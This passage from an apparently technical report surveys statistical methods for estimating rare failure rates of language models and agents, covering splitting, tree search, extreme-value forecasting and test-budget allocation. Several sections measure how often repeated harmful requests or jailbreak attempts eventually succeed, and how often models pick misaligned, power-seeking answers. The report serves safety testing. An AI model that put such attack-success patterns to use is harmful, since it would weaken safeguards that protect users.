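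Grouping by internal state requires access to the model's activations, which providers' interfaces don't give. Without that access, the tester has to use a score based on the text, which made the method worse than plain sampling in the story experiment. Yang and colleagues also got poor results from a related method that copied the unfinished outputs most likely to produce a target token. Its average efficiency was 0.87 on ten events with rates between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. The method had copied a few promising beginnings many times, so most of the sample came from them.

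### Splitting inside the model

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies adaptive splitting to a model's activations instead of to its unfinished text. It addresses a problem from Wu and Hilton, which is to estimate how often a random input makes a model at temperature zero choose a particular token. The method draws activations from a distribution fitted to those that ordinary inputs produce, and scores each one by how far the target token leads or trails its strongest competitor. In each round it discards the lowest-scoring activations, copies the rest, and makes small random changes to the copies while keeping their scores above the current threshold. It repeats this until the model chooses the target token.

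The paper tests this on Wu and Hilton's one-, two- and four-layer models, using 256 tokens from the same range of rates. Methods that search for real inputs often found none that worked and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting mostly avoided zero estimates, but its estimates are for the fitted distribution, and some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text.

The paper's scoring rule for comparing estimates is useful more widely. If p is the true rate and p̂ the estimate, the penalty is

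p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same for common and rare events. The exponent α controls how heavily low estimates are penalised relative to high ones. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high, and at α = 2 it gets nearly five times the penalty. Ordinary squared error corresponds to α = 0, which is a strange choice for safety testing because it penalises the high estimate 100 times as much as the low one.

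The best method depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting did better than the older extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release an agent has good reason to prefer α = 2, and should choose it before comparing the methods.

### Rewriting finished texts

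*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* branches from finished texts instead. Each random edit described earlier cuts a text at a random point and has the model rewrite everything after the cut. The preference for extreme scores grows stronger as the edits go on.

The paper used TinyStories-8M and looked for stories that were unusually hard to read, or unusually probable or improbable. For each measure, it generated about 400 million tokens with the rewriting method and the same number by plain sampling. The rewriting method estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could reach. But there was nothing to check the most extreme estimates against, and some changed by nearly their full value when the number of rewrites doubled.

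Readability suits this method because a text can become slightly harder to read with each rewrite, whereas a file is either deleted or not. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the method found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even though they gave it a score that rewarded getting closer to the event. The standard convergence check did not detect the problem, because it compares several series of rewrites with one another, and series that have all missed the same rare event still agree.

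The amount of computation would be a problem for agents as well. The readability experiment used about 8 million texts, and each rewrite of an agent's transcript requires restoring a snapshot and finishing another run.

### Searching the tree of runs

An agent's possible runs form a tree that branches at every token. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that testers should search this tree systematically instead of sampling from it. In principle, their framework, BOA, examines every run whose probability is above a chosen limit, the *likelihood budget*. It either finds an unsafe run and reports its probability, or shows that no run within the budget is unsafe. BOA's *safety score* is the share of the in-budget runs' total probability that belongs to safe runs.

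Long runs are all improbable, so the limit depends on length. A run of n tokens is within budget if its probability is at least ε times the average probability of the first n tokens, where ε is a small number that the tester chooses. Even a small ε can exclude most of a model's runs. For example, a model might choose between two tokens at every step, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A few relatively likely runs dominate the average. With ε at 1 in 1,000, a 100-token run is within budget only if it contains at most seven of the less likely tokens, and 79% of runs contain more. A search could check every run within budget and find nothing unsafe, yet leave most of the model's behaviour untested.

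In practice, BOA doesn't exhaust the budget either. It extends runs four tokens at a time, trying up to ten continuations at each point. It explores broadly at first, then concentrates on the branches that look least safe. Where it has to stop early, it samples a few continuations and averages their verdicts. The safety score in the experiments is therefore an estimate based on the runs BOA explored.

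Lin and colleagues tested four open models on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, with up to ten minutes for each prompt. The two safest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, averaged safety scores of 0.53 and 0.52. On the prompts where all four models had behaved safely at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.88, so BOA found unsafe behaviour that a single run had missed. But the experiment compared BOA only with that single run, and at scores like these, a few dozen ordinary runs would probably have found much of the same behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't show that search can find failures that happen once in a million runs.

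### What a lower bound from search proves

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses a similar search to prove a lower bound on a failure rate. Different branches of the tree can't overlap, so the total probability of the harmful branches found so far can't exceed p. Unlike a confidence limit, which is sometimes wrong, this bound always holds, and further searching can only raise it. The search can use any guess about which branches are harmful, because a bad guess only weakens the bound.

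The method assumes that an answer stays harmful once it becomes harmful, so the search can count a whole branch as harmful as soon as its beginning is. Deleting a file fits this assumption only if the tester counts every deletion as a failure. If failure means the file is missing at the end of the run, the agent might still restore it from a backup.

In one experiment, the search proved that Llama-3.2-3B's failure rate on a dangerous request was at least about 1 in 2 million at the usual temperatures. Plain sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no failures, but that budget allowed fewer than a hundred short answers. The exact upper bound from those answers was about 5%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 2 million to about 5%, a factor of about 100,000.

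For Phi-4 and a different request, the proven lower bound on the rate ranged from about 4 in 10^34 at a temperature of 0.4 to 2 in 10^14 at a temperature of 1. The smaller bound proves that harm is possible, but at a billion answers a day, a rate that low would produce one harmful answer in more than 10^24 days. The true rate could be far higher. In both experiments the grader was a short list of forbidden words, so the bounds apply to answers that contain those words, including refusals that mention one.

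Such bounds are almost useless for long runs. If the model gives each token in a 1,000-token transcript a probability of 0.8, the whole transcript has a probability of about 1 in 10^97. Finding one failed run with that probability would prove almost nothing about the failure rate, even if the agent failed every time. The bound is informative only when the failure is decided within a few tokens, or when the search can start from a snapshot whose probability the tester has already estimated.

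An upper bound on the failure rate is even harder to prove. The search would have to find safe runs that together account for nearly all of the probability, and follow each one to the end, because a run that starts safely can still fail later. To prove that an agent fails less than once in a million runs, the safe runs it found would need a combined probability of more than 99.9999%.

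## Extrapolating from measured failure rates

Reweighting, splitting and search all apply to one task at a time. A company whose agent will receive 100,000 different requests also wants to know how often the agent will fail on the worst of them, and it can't test them all. With extrapolation, testers measure failure rates on a sample of tasks and use the pattern among them to predict the rates on untested tasks. They can also predict how many tasks will produce a failure after far more runs than they can carry out.

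### A line through the ten highest rates

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's failure rates on m test requests to forecast the highest failure rate among n future requests, where n is much larger than m. The method has four steps.

1. Estimate the failure rate p of each test request.
2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score is about −3.0 for a rate of one in a billion, −1.5 for 1 in 100 and 2.3 for 90%.
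3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all requests would score higher than each one. For the i-th highest, the estimate is i/(m + 1). Then fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n. The score there is −(ln n + b)/a, and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast.

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 requests and finds that the highest failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. For simplicity, the tester draws the line through these two points only. About 1 request in 100 has a rate of at least 10^−6, and about 1 in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10^−4. On the score's scale, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, so it goes from −6 at 100 requests to −4 at 1,000, −2.67 at 10,000 and −1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests is 10^−1.78,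 or about 1 in 60. The forecast never exceeds 1, however far the tester extends the line.

### Why the points might lie on a line

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main results is that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of only three types of distribution after rescaling. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the probability that the largest draw exceeds x is

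1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/σ)

and μ and σ set the location and the spread. When x is large, ε is small and the probability is close to ε. Its logarithm is then −(x − μ)/σ, which is a straight line in x. The tail of the individual scores has the same slope, because at very high x the largest of N draws is about N times as likely to exceed x as a single draw is.

The theory doesn't determine which of the three types the scores should follow. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing effort. Taking the worst of n requests is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar line. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that it works.

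Scores whose maximum tends towards a Gumbel distribution may still not have a straight tail over the range that matters. For a bell curve, for example, a line through the top 1% and top 0.1% points reaches 4.6 standard deviations above the mean at 1 in 100,000, but the true value is 4.3, so the forecast would be too high. If the tail curved the other way, the forecast would be too low.

### Forecasting 90,000 requests from 1,000

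Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each question, and the researchers calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would answer a request with a fixed harmful sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the model, so they didn't need to sample answers. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

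The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while the comparison method, a log-normal fit, was too low in 72%. That method fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many ordinary requests determine the shape of the tail.

The table gives the average error of both methods in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a separate test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). One of the choices for each question was misaligned, for example because it involved seeking power.

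| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests for which a keyword in the sentence exceeds a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that at least one request produces the sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned answer more likely than not | 1.05 | 4.1 |

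The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The score probably explains much of this. An error of 0.1 in the score turns a probability of 10^−20 into about 10^−18, but turns 10% into only about 12%. An exact sentence tends to have a very low probability, so a small error in the line changes the forecast by a very large factor.

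The most relevant test for agents used ordinary sampling. Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests, or 500 answers to each where harmful ones were especially rare, and counted those that contained the relevant keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed 50%.

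Someone testing an agent would also have to count failures, and 100 runs of each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $326,000 at the earlier median of $3.26 per run. Most tasks with a failure rate well below 1 in 100 would still show no failures, and a measured rate of zero can't be given a score. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure the rates, or dropping requests early if they are unlikely to be among the ten highest, but dropping requests early doesn't help when no task has shown a failure.

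### Where the line goes wrong

Even if the tail is exactly straight, the most efficient fit to ten points has a relative standard error of about 1/√10, or 32%, in the slope. In the example above, that error alone gives the forecast of 1 in 60 a 95% range from roughly 1 in 900 to 1 in 12. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which requests are in the test set, and they leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

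In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user requests marked as toxic, taken from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

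They trace the forecast's error to three sources. One is noise from the small number of points, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that about 1 request in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but on a logarithmic scale the average is nearer 1 in 1,800. The line therefore rises too fast, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low. Another source is curvature in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

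The third source, a rare kind of request that the test set lacks, always makes the forecast too low. For the file-management agent, this might be a request involving a folder that links to protected files stored elsewhere. If 1 task in 5,000 involves such a folder, a test of 1,000 tasks has an 82% chance of including none. Another 90,000 tasks would include about 18 of them. If the agent deletes a protected file in half its runs on those tasks, the highest failure rate is 50%, whatever the line through the other tasks predicts.

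This probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. For each question, Jones and colleagues generated all their requests with one model following one instruction, so the requests were fairly uniform. Real users' requests are much more varied. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also finds that failures concentrate in particular kinds of input.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for later use, and train the model so that the line from the test set predicts the highest scores in the larger set. In one experiment, a simple agent crossed a grid while avoiding traps. Only about 0.15% of layouts had traps, so a test set of 96 layouts usually contained none. The new training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14,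 but ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, the new training reduced the error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary training. The approach requires the ability to train the model and an existing large set of tasks that includes the rare kind.

### A beta distribution of failure rates

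The second approach predicts how many tasks will fail at least once over many runs. If a task fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially with n. Across a suite, the share of tasks that have not yet failed shrinks more slowly, because tasks with high failure rates fail early and the remaining tasks have low rates.

To calculate that share, the tester assumes that the failure rates follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Its two parameters, α and β, allow many different shapes. The average of (1 − p)^n over this distribution is the chance that a randomly chosen task has no failures in n runs:

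∫ (1 − p)^n × p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β) = B(α, β + n) / B(α, β)

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the density add up to 1. In terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers, this is

Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + n) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + n)]

For large n, the share of clean tasks is close to [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × n^(−α). This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in runs divides the share by about 10^α.

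With α = 1 and β = 99, the average failure rate is 1 in 100 and the exact formula simplifies to 99/(99 + n). After 1,000 runs of each task, 9% of the tasks would still have no recorded failures. If every task had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100, only 0.004% would have none.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove a more general result, stated for successes. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent α appears if and only if the density of the rates is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero. They also describe an exception, in which Llama 3 8B received harmful requests repeatedly and the share of requests that had not yet produced a harmful answer fell faster than any power law. Every request eventually produced one, so no group of requests had rates close to zero.

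The forecast for many runs therefore depends on how many tasks have very low failure rates, and the tester has usually seen no failures on those tasks.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate α and β from the number of events on each task. They choose the values that make the observed counts most probable, which allows for the fact that a task with no events in n attempts may still have a rate above zero. If F is the share of tasks with at least one event in n attempts, their forecast for N attempts is

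1 − (1 − F) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of tasks have an event within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests in 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that would produce a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts. The beta model's forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's true rate equals its observed rate, had an error of 12.04 points. It assigns zero probability of a harmful answer to every request that produced none in 100 attempts. In one case the actual share was 92.6%, and the beta model predicted 89.4% while the simpler method predicted 77.2%.

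In these tests, between 72% and 100% of the requests produced a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts, so there were plenty of events to fit. An error of 1.66 percentage points is small next to 90%, but a forecast with that error would be useless to a tester who wants to know whether 0.1% of tasks will ever fail. The forecasts also extended only ten times beyond the data. Feng and colleagues' confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in α, not error in F or the possibility that the rates don't follow a beta distribution.

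*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* fits the same model to mathematics and programming problems as well as harmful requests, and compares it with two older methods. One, the straight-line extension of pass@k described earlier, can go wrong if the share of unsolved problems is the sum of two power laws, a large one that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly. Results at small k mainly reflect the quickly shrinking term, but the other dominates at large k. The other method, from Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the observed rates into bins before fitting a curve, and its predictions for large k were consistently too low.

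The beta model gave the most accurate predictions overall, but the paper proves only that these predictions converge to the values implied by the best-fitting beta distribution. If the true rates follow a different distribution, the predictions can stay wrong however much data the tester collects. The 10,000 attempts per problem used to check the predictions were too few to test the model on rates below about 1 in 10,000.

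Some of an agent's tasks may have a failure rate of exactly zero. For example, an agent can't delete a protected file from a folder that has none. Under the beta model, every task eventually fails if the tester runs it enough times, so a forecast over many runs would count these tasks as future failures. If no task has failed yet, the forecast can instead be too low, because the best fit sets every failure rate to zero. The 200 clean runs of the file-management agent would produce a forecast that the agent never fails.

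### Forecasting from the measured rates alone

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk from unseen requests without fitting a curve. They used their proposal models to estimate the failure rates for 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 in total. A random 30% served as the test set and the rest stood in for later use. If F(τ) is the share of test requests with a failure rate of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a higher rate is

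1 − F(τ)^n

For instance, if 1% of the test requests have a rate above τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests does too. The forecasts closely matched the results on the other 70% of requests.

The formula assumes only that the new requests are independent draws from the same distribution, but it can't predict a rate higher than any in the test set. If no test request exceeds τ, it gives a probability of zero however large n is. The test was also fairly easy, because a random split leaves nearly every original request with rewordings on both sides. The result shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is useful because rewording a request can change its failure rate greatly. The Phi-4 request mentioned earlier had an estimated rate of 5 in a trillion, but one of its rewordings had a rate of 1.5 in 1,000. Requests about something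 entirely new could behave differently, though.

Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Jones and colleagues mostly had to use the probability of one fixed sentence because sampling took too much compute. Estimates from a proposal model could replace that probability.

### What an evaluator can check

An evaluator can check how much a forecast depends on a few extreme scores by refitting the line to the top 5, 20 or 50 scores, or to random resamples of the tasks. Schwarzer and Niekum used 50 of 250 scores for some of their work, because fitting fewer gives large errors even when the tail is exactly straight. Using more scores makes the slope more precise, but it also brings in ordinary tasks that may not belong to the tail.

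The evaluator can also test either model on existing data, by using 100 tasks to forecast the worst of the other 900, or the first 10 runs of each task to forecast the next 90. Poor forecasts are a good reason to reject the model, but accurate ones support it only over the range tested, since the curve may bend beyond that range.

A separate cause of failure is much harder to rule out. If a kind of task is missing from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on its share of all tasks. Up to about 270 of the next 90,000 tasks could be of that kind, and the test provides no evidence about how often the agent fails on them. Someone who knows the work may think of missing cases, such as the linked folder, and test them directly, which is likely to be more useful than a better curve.

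An evaluator can't fully check before release whether later tasks will come from the same distribution as the test tasks. The evaluator can compare the test tasks with records of earlier use, but Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be very close by standard measures and still have very different highest scores once the number of tasks is large enough. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* found that the estimated probability of a severe behaviour varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and it warns against reading its estimates as rates in actual use. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, when the new requests come from actual users, but by then those users already have access to the agent.

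## More tasks or more runs per task

The file-management agent's 200 clean runs all used the same folder. The tester could instead have run the agent once in each of 200 different folders, chosen at random from folders like those users have. If those runs were also clean, the 95% upper bound would again be 1.5%, but it would apply to the agent's average failure rate across such folders. The rate in any one folder would remain almost unknown. On a limited budget, the choice between these two designs, or something in between, depends on which failure rate the tester wants to know.

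### Two sources of error

Suppose a tester draws M tasks at random from a wider population and runs each one N times. Task i has failure rate p_i, and the average rate over the population is μ. The observed rate on task i differs from μ by

(p_i − μ) + (observed rate − p_i)

The left-hand bracket is the gap between this task and the average task. Its variance across the population is the *between-task variance*, τ². The right-hand bracket is luck in the runs. For a single run its variance is p_i(1 − p_i), and the average of this over all tasks is the *within-task variance*, w. Averaging N runs divides it by N. Luck averages out to zero whatever the task's failure rate, so the two brackets are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over M independent tasks then divides the total by M:

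variance of the mean = (τ² + w/N) / M

If the tester cares only about the tasks in the suite, those tasks are not a random draw, so τ² drops out. The variance is then w/(MN), with w now averaged over the suite, and it approaches zero as the number of runs per task grows. If the tester wants the failure rate for the wider population of tasks, extra runs per task shrink only the w/N part, and the variance never falls below τ²/M.

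Milletarì and Kundu, who derive the same formula for success rates, illustrate it with 20 simulated tasks. They drew each task's success rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 runs of each task. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, which would be right only if they came from 400 different tasks. The correct standard error is 0.073 for the wider population of tasks, nearly three times as large, and 0.020 for these 20 tasks alone. Unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would lower the standard error for the wider population only from 0.073 to 0.071.

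Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same error in both directions with real models. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. For GPT-4.1, the pooled 95% interval was 8.6 percentage points wide. That was too narrow for new problems of this kind, where the correct width was 18.2 points, and too wide for these 99, where it was 4.1 points.

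### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance in single-run outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + w)

It is 1 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, and 0 if every task has the same failure rate. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same randomly chosen task, so it serves as ρ in the earlier formula for grouped runs.

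Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured it in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), using the three difficulty levels of GAIA and 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several documents. They ran each question 64 times. The table shows results for two of the models they tested, both with web search.

| Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o correlation | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 correlation |
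|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their estimates kept falling until about those numbers of runs. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 1, the estimate fell from 0.648 with two runs to 0.561 with 64. Most of that fall comes from their formula, which treats the variance of the observed task averages as the between-task variance, τ². The variance of those averages is actually τ² + w/N, so the formula overestimates τ² when N is small. Given the 64-run estimate, this bias alone would produce an estimate of 0.638 with two runs.

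Subtracting w/N removes the bias. Zhou and colleagues did this and found that two or three runs on half their problems predicted the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08. The recommended 32 runs therefore seems to be more than is needed to estimate the correlation, at least when failures are common.

Mustahsan and colleagues also use the correlation to measure the agent's reliability, and would trust a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. But the correlation is a poor measure of reliability because it depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that fails every task exactly once in 2,000 runs has a correlation of 0, which counts as poor reliability on their scale. For rare failures, the correlation is better read as measuring how concentrated the failures are.

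### Splitting the budget

Suppose adding tasks uses no resources beyond the runs themselves, so only the total number of runs, MN, matters. For a fixed total, the w/(MN) part of the variance does not depend on how the runs are split among tasks, and the τ²/M part is smallest with as many tasks as possible. Running each task once is therefore best for estimating the population mean, which supports the single-run benchmarks discussed earlier. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Four runs of each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs of each of 10 tasks.

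But somebody has to write each new task, build its environment and check its grader. Suppose a new task costs c_t and each run costs c_r. A budget B pays for B/(c_t + N × c_r) tasks, so the variance is

(τ² + w/N) × (c_t + N × c_r) / B

When multiplied out, only two terms depend on N. One is τ² × N × c_r, which grows with N, and the other is w × c_t/N, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

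N = √[(w/τ²) × (c_t/c_r)]

For Zhou and colleagues' problems, w/τ² was about 0.28, so five runs per problem would be best if a new problem cost as much as 88 runs. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 3, w/τ² was about 2.3, so about 14 runs per task would be best at the same cost ratio.

The tester doesn't need to know the costs precisely. If five runs per problem seemed best but problems actually cost ten times as much as assumed, the interval would be only 1.3% wider than with the ideal number of runs. If they cost a tenth as much, it would be 9% wider. On these problems, even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval for new problems by only 14% compared with a single run. However, the test used single answers at a temperature of 0.3, and agents at higher temperatures may vary more from run to run.

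Comparing two agents on the same tasks can reverse the advice. Sharing tasks cancels most of the effect of their difficulty, so τ² for the difference between the agents is small, while w includes the random variation in both agents' runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that run noise usually exceeded question noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models had to be about 8 points to be statistically significant with one run per problem, but only 2 to 4 points with enough repeated runs. On another benchmark, run noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, so the balance has to be measured at the settings people will use.

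No fixed number of tasks works for every suite. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) used published results to test how large a subset of tasks must be to support the same comparisons as the full benchmark. The subset had to include 15% of the tasks in AppWorld and 90% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

### Unequal runs on a fixed suite

A tester who wants only the mean over a fixed suite can do better than giving every task the same number of runs. If task i gets n_i runs, the variance of the estimated mean is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i over the tasks, divided by M². For a given total number of runs, the variance is smallest when n_i is proportional to √[p_i(1 − p_i)] (Neyman allocation). A task that fails half the time should get about five times as many runs as one that fails 1% of the time. The tester must then average within each task before averaging across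 tasks, or the tasks with the most runs will count too heavily.

But the tester doesn't know the rates in advance. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) first run every task the same small number of times, then use the results to allocate the remaining runs. Across 107 combinations of a model and a benchmark, this reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% with a budget of 8 runs per task and 33.6% with 64. Knowing the true rates would have reduced it by about 60%.

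Their method gives every task at least one more run after the pilot, and treats a task with no failures so far as still uncertain. This matters a great deal when failures are rare, because a tester who put the pilot's observed rates straight into the formula would stop testing every task that hadn't yet failed, which would be nearly all of them.

One run per task can't show whether repeated runs would agree. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats a random subset of tasks. With 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 runs, it runs every task once and a random 220 a second time. The paper compares this with drawing 1,100 runs at random from five planned runs of every task. Its design gave narrower 95% intervals for the average over all the planned runs in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

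### Concentrated and evenly spread failures

For rare failures, the mean may not be what matters. Two suites of 100 tasks can have the same mean failure rate of 0.05% but distribute the failures differently. In the first, one task fails 5% of the time and the rest never fail. In the second, every task fails 0.05% of the time.

| | One task fails 5% of the time | Every task fails 0.05% of the time |
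|---|---|---|
| Chance of any failure with one run per task | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Expected failures with 100 runs per task | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that some task fails at least three times in its 100 runs | 88% | 0.2% |
| Chance that a user who repeats the worst task 100 times sees a failure | 99% | 5% |

One run per task can't distinguish the suites, because a single failure looks the same in both. With 100 runs per task, the suites still have the same expected number of failures, but in one of them every failure comes from the same task. As with the two 90% agents compared earlier, a company can work around one bad task but not failures spread over the whole suite.

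The intraclass correlation is 0 for the evenly spread suite and only about 0.05 for the concentrated one, because the outcome of a single run depends mostly on chance when failures are rare. In the concentrated suite, the ratio w/τ² is about 19. If a new task costs as much as 88 runs, the formula above gives an optimum of about 41 runs per task for estimating the population mean, far more than for ordinary scores.

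Even then, 100 tasks are too few for a good estimate of that mean. If 1% of all tasks fail 5% of the time and the rest never fail, a random suite of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of the tasks that can fail. The standard error can't fall below about 0.05%, which is as large as the mean.

### Why a pooled bound can hide the worst task

If the tester runs each of the 100 tasks 100 times and sees no failures in the 10,000 runs, the rule of three puts the suite's mean failure rate below 0.03%. A single task could still fail as much as 3% of the time if the others never fail, because the mean is taken over 100 tasks. In general, the worst task's rate can be as high as the mean multiplied by the number of tasks.

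The clean runs do support a bound on the worst task's failure rate, based on the 100 runs of each task. If any task failed more than 2.95% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in the whole test would be below 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that no task in the suite fails more than 2.95% of the time. The tester doesn't need to correct for testing 100 tasks, because a single failure on any of them would have invalidated this bound.

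Picking out the task with the most failures exaggerates its failure rate. In the evenly spread suite, that task will usually have failed once or twice in its 100 runs, so its observed rate of 1% or 2% will be 20 or 40 times its true rate. The tester should estimate that task's rate from new runs.

### Choosing which tasks to run again

A large experiment suggests that failures can be highly concentrated. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They drew five answers to each prompt and then 150 more in a separate test.

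| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that failed, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of answers that failed, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |

Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the mean, but did not reveal most of the prompts that could fail. If Gemma's failures had been spread evenly across prompts, about 61% of prompts would have failed at least once in 150 answers. Only 5% did, and those prompts failed about 12% of the time on average. The grader may account for some of this concentration. It was another language model, and it agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers. A grader that always misjudges the answers to certain prompts would produce the same pattern.

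Broadwater and Broadwater then asked which of the prompts with no failures in five answers were worth testing further. They trained a program on only the five-answer results to predict failures from a prompt's wording, and ranked each prompt using a version trained without prompts of the same intent. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well. The program's ranking is more useful than choosing at random, but the other 90% of prompts still contained most of the hidden failures, so a low rank does not show that a prompt is safe.

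*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tests a similar idea on an agent, using 824 recorded runs of 70 airline tasks from τ-bench. After each run, a program updates its estimate of every task's failure rate. It then draws a plausible rate for each task, multiplies it by a score for how harmful a failure would be, and runs the task with the highest result. With 50 runs, this method found 3.5 times as much harm-weighted failure as dividing the runs equally among the tasks.

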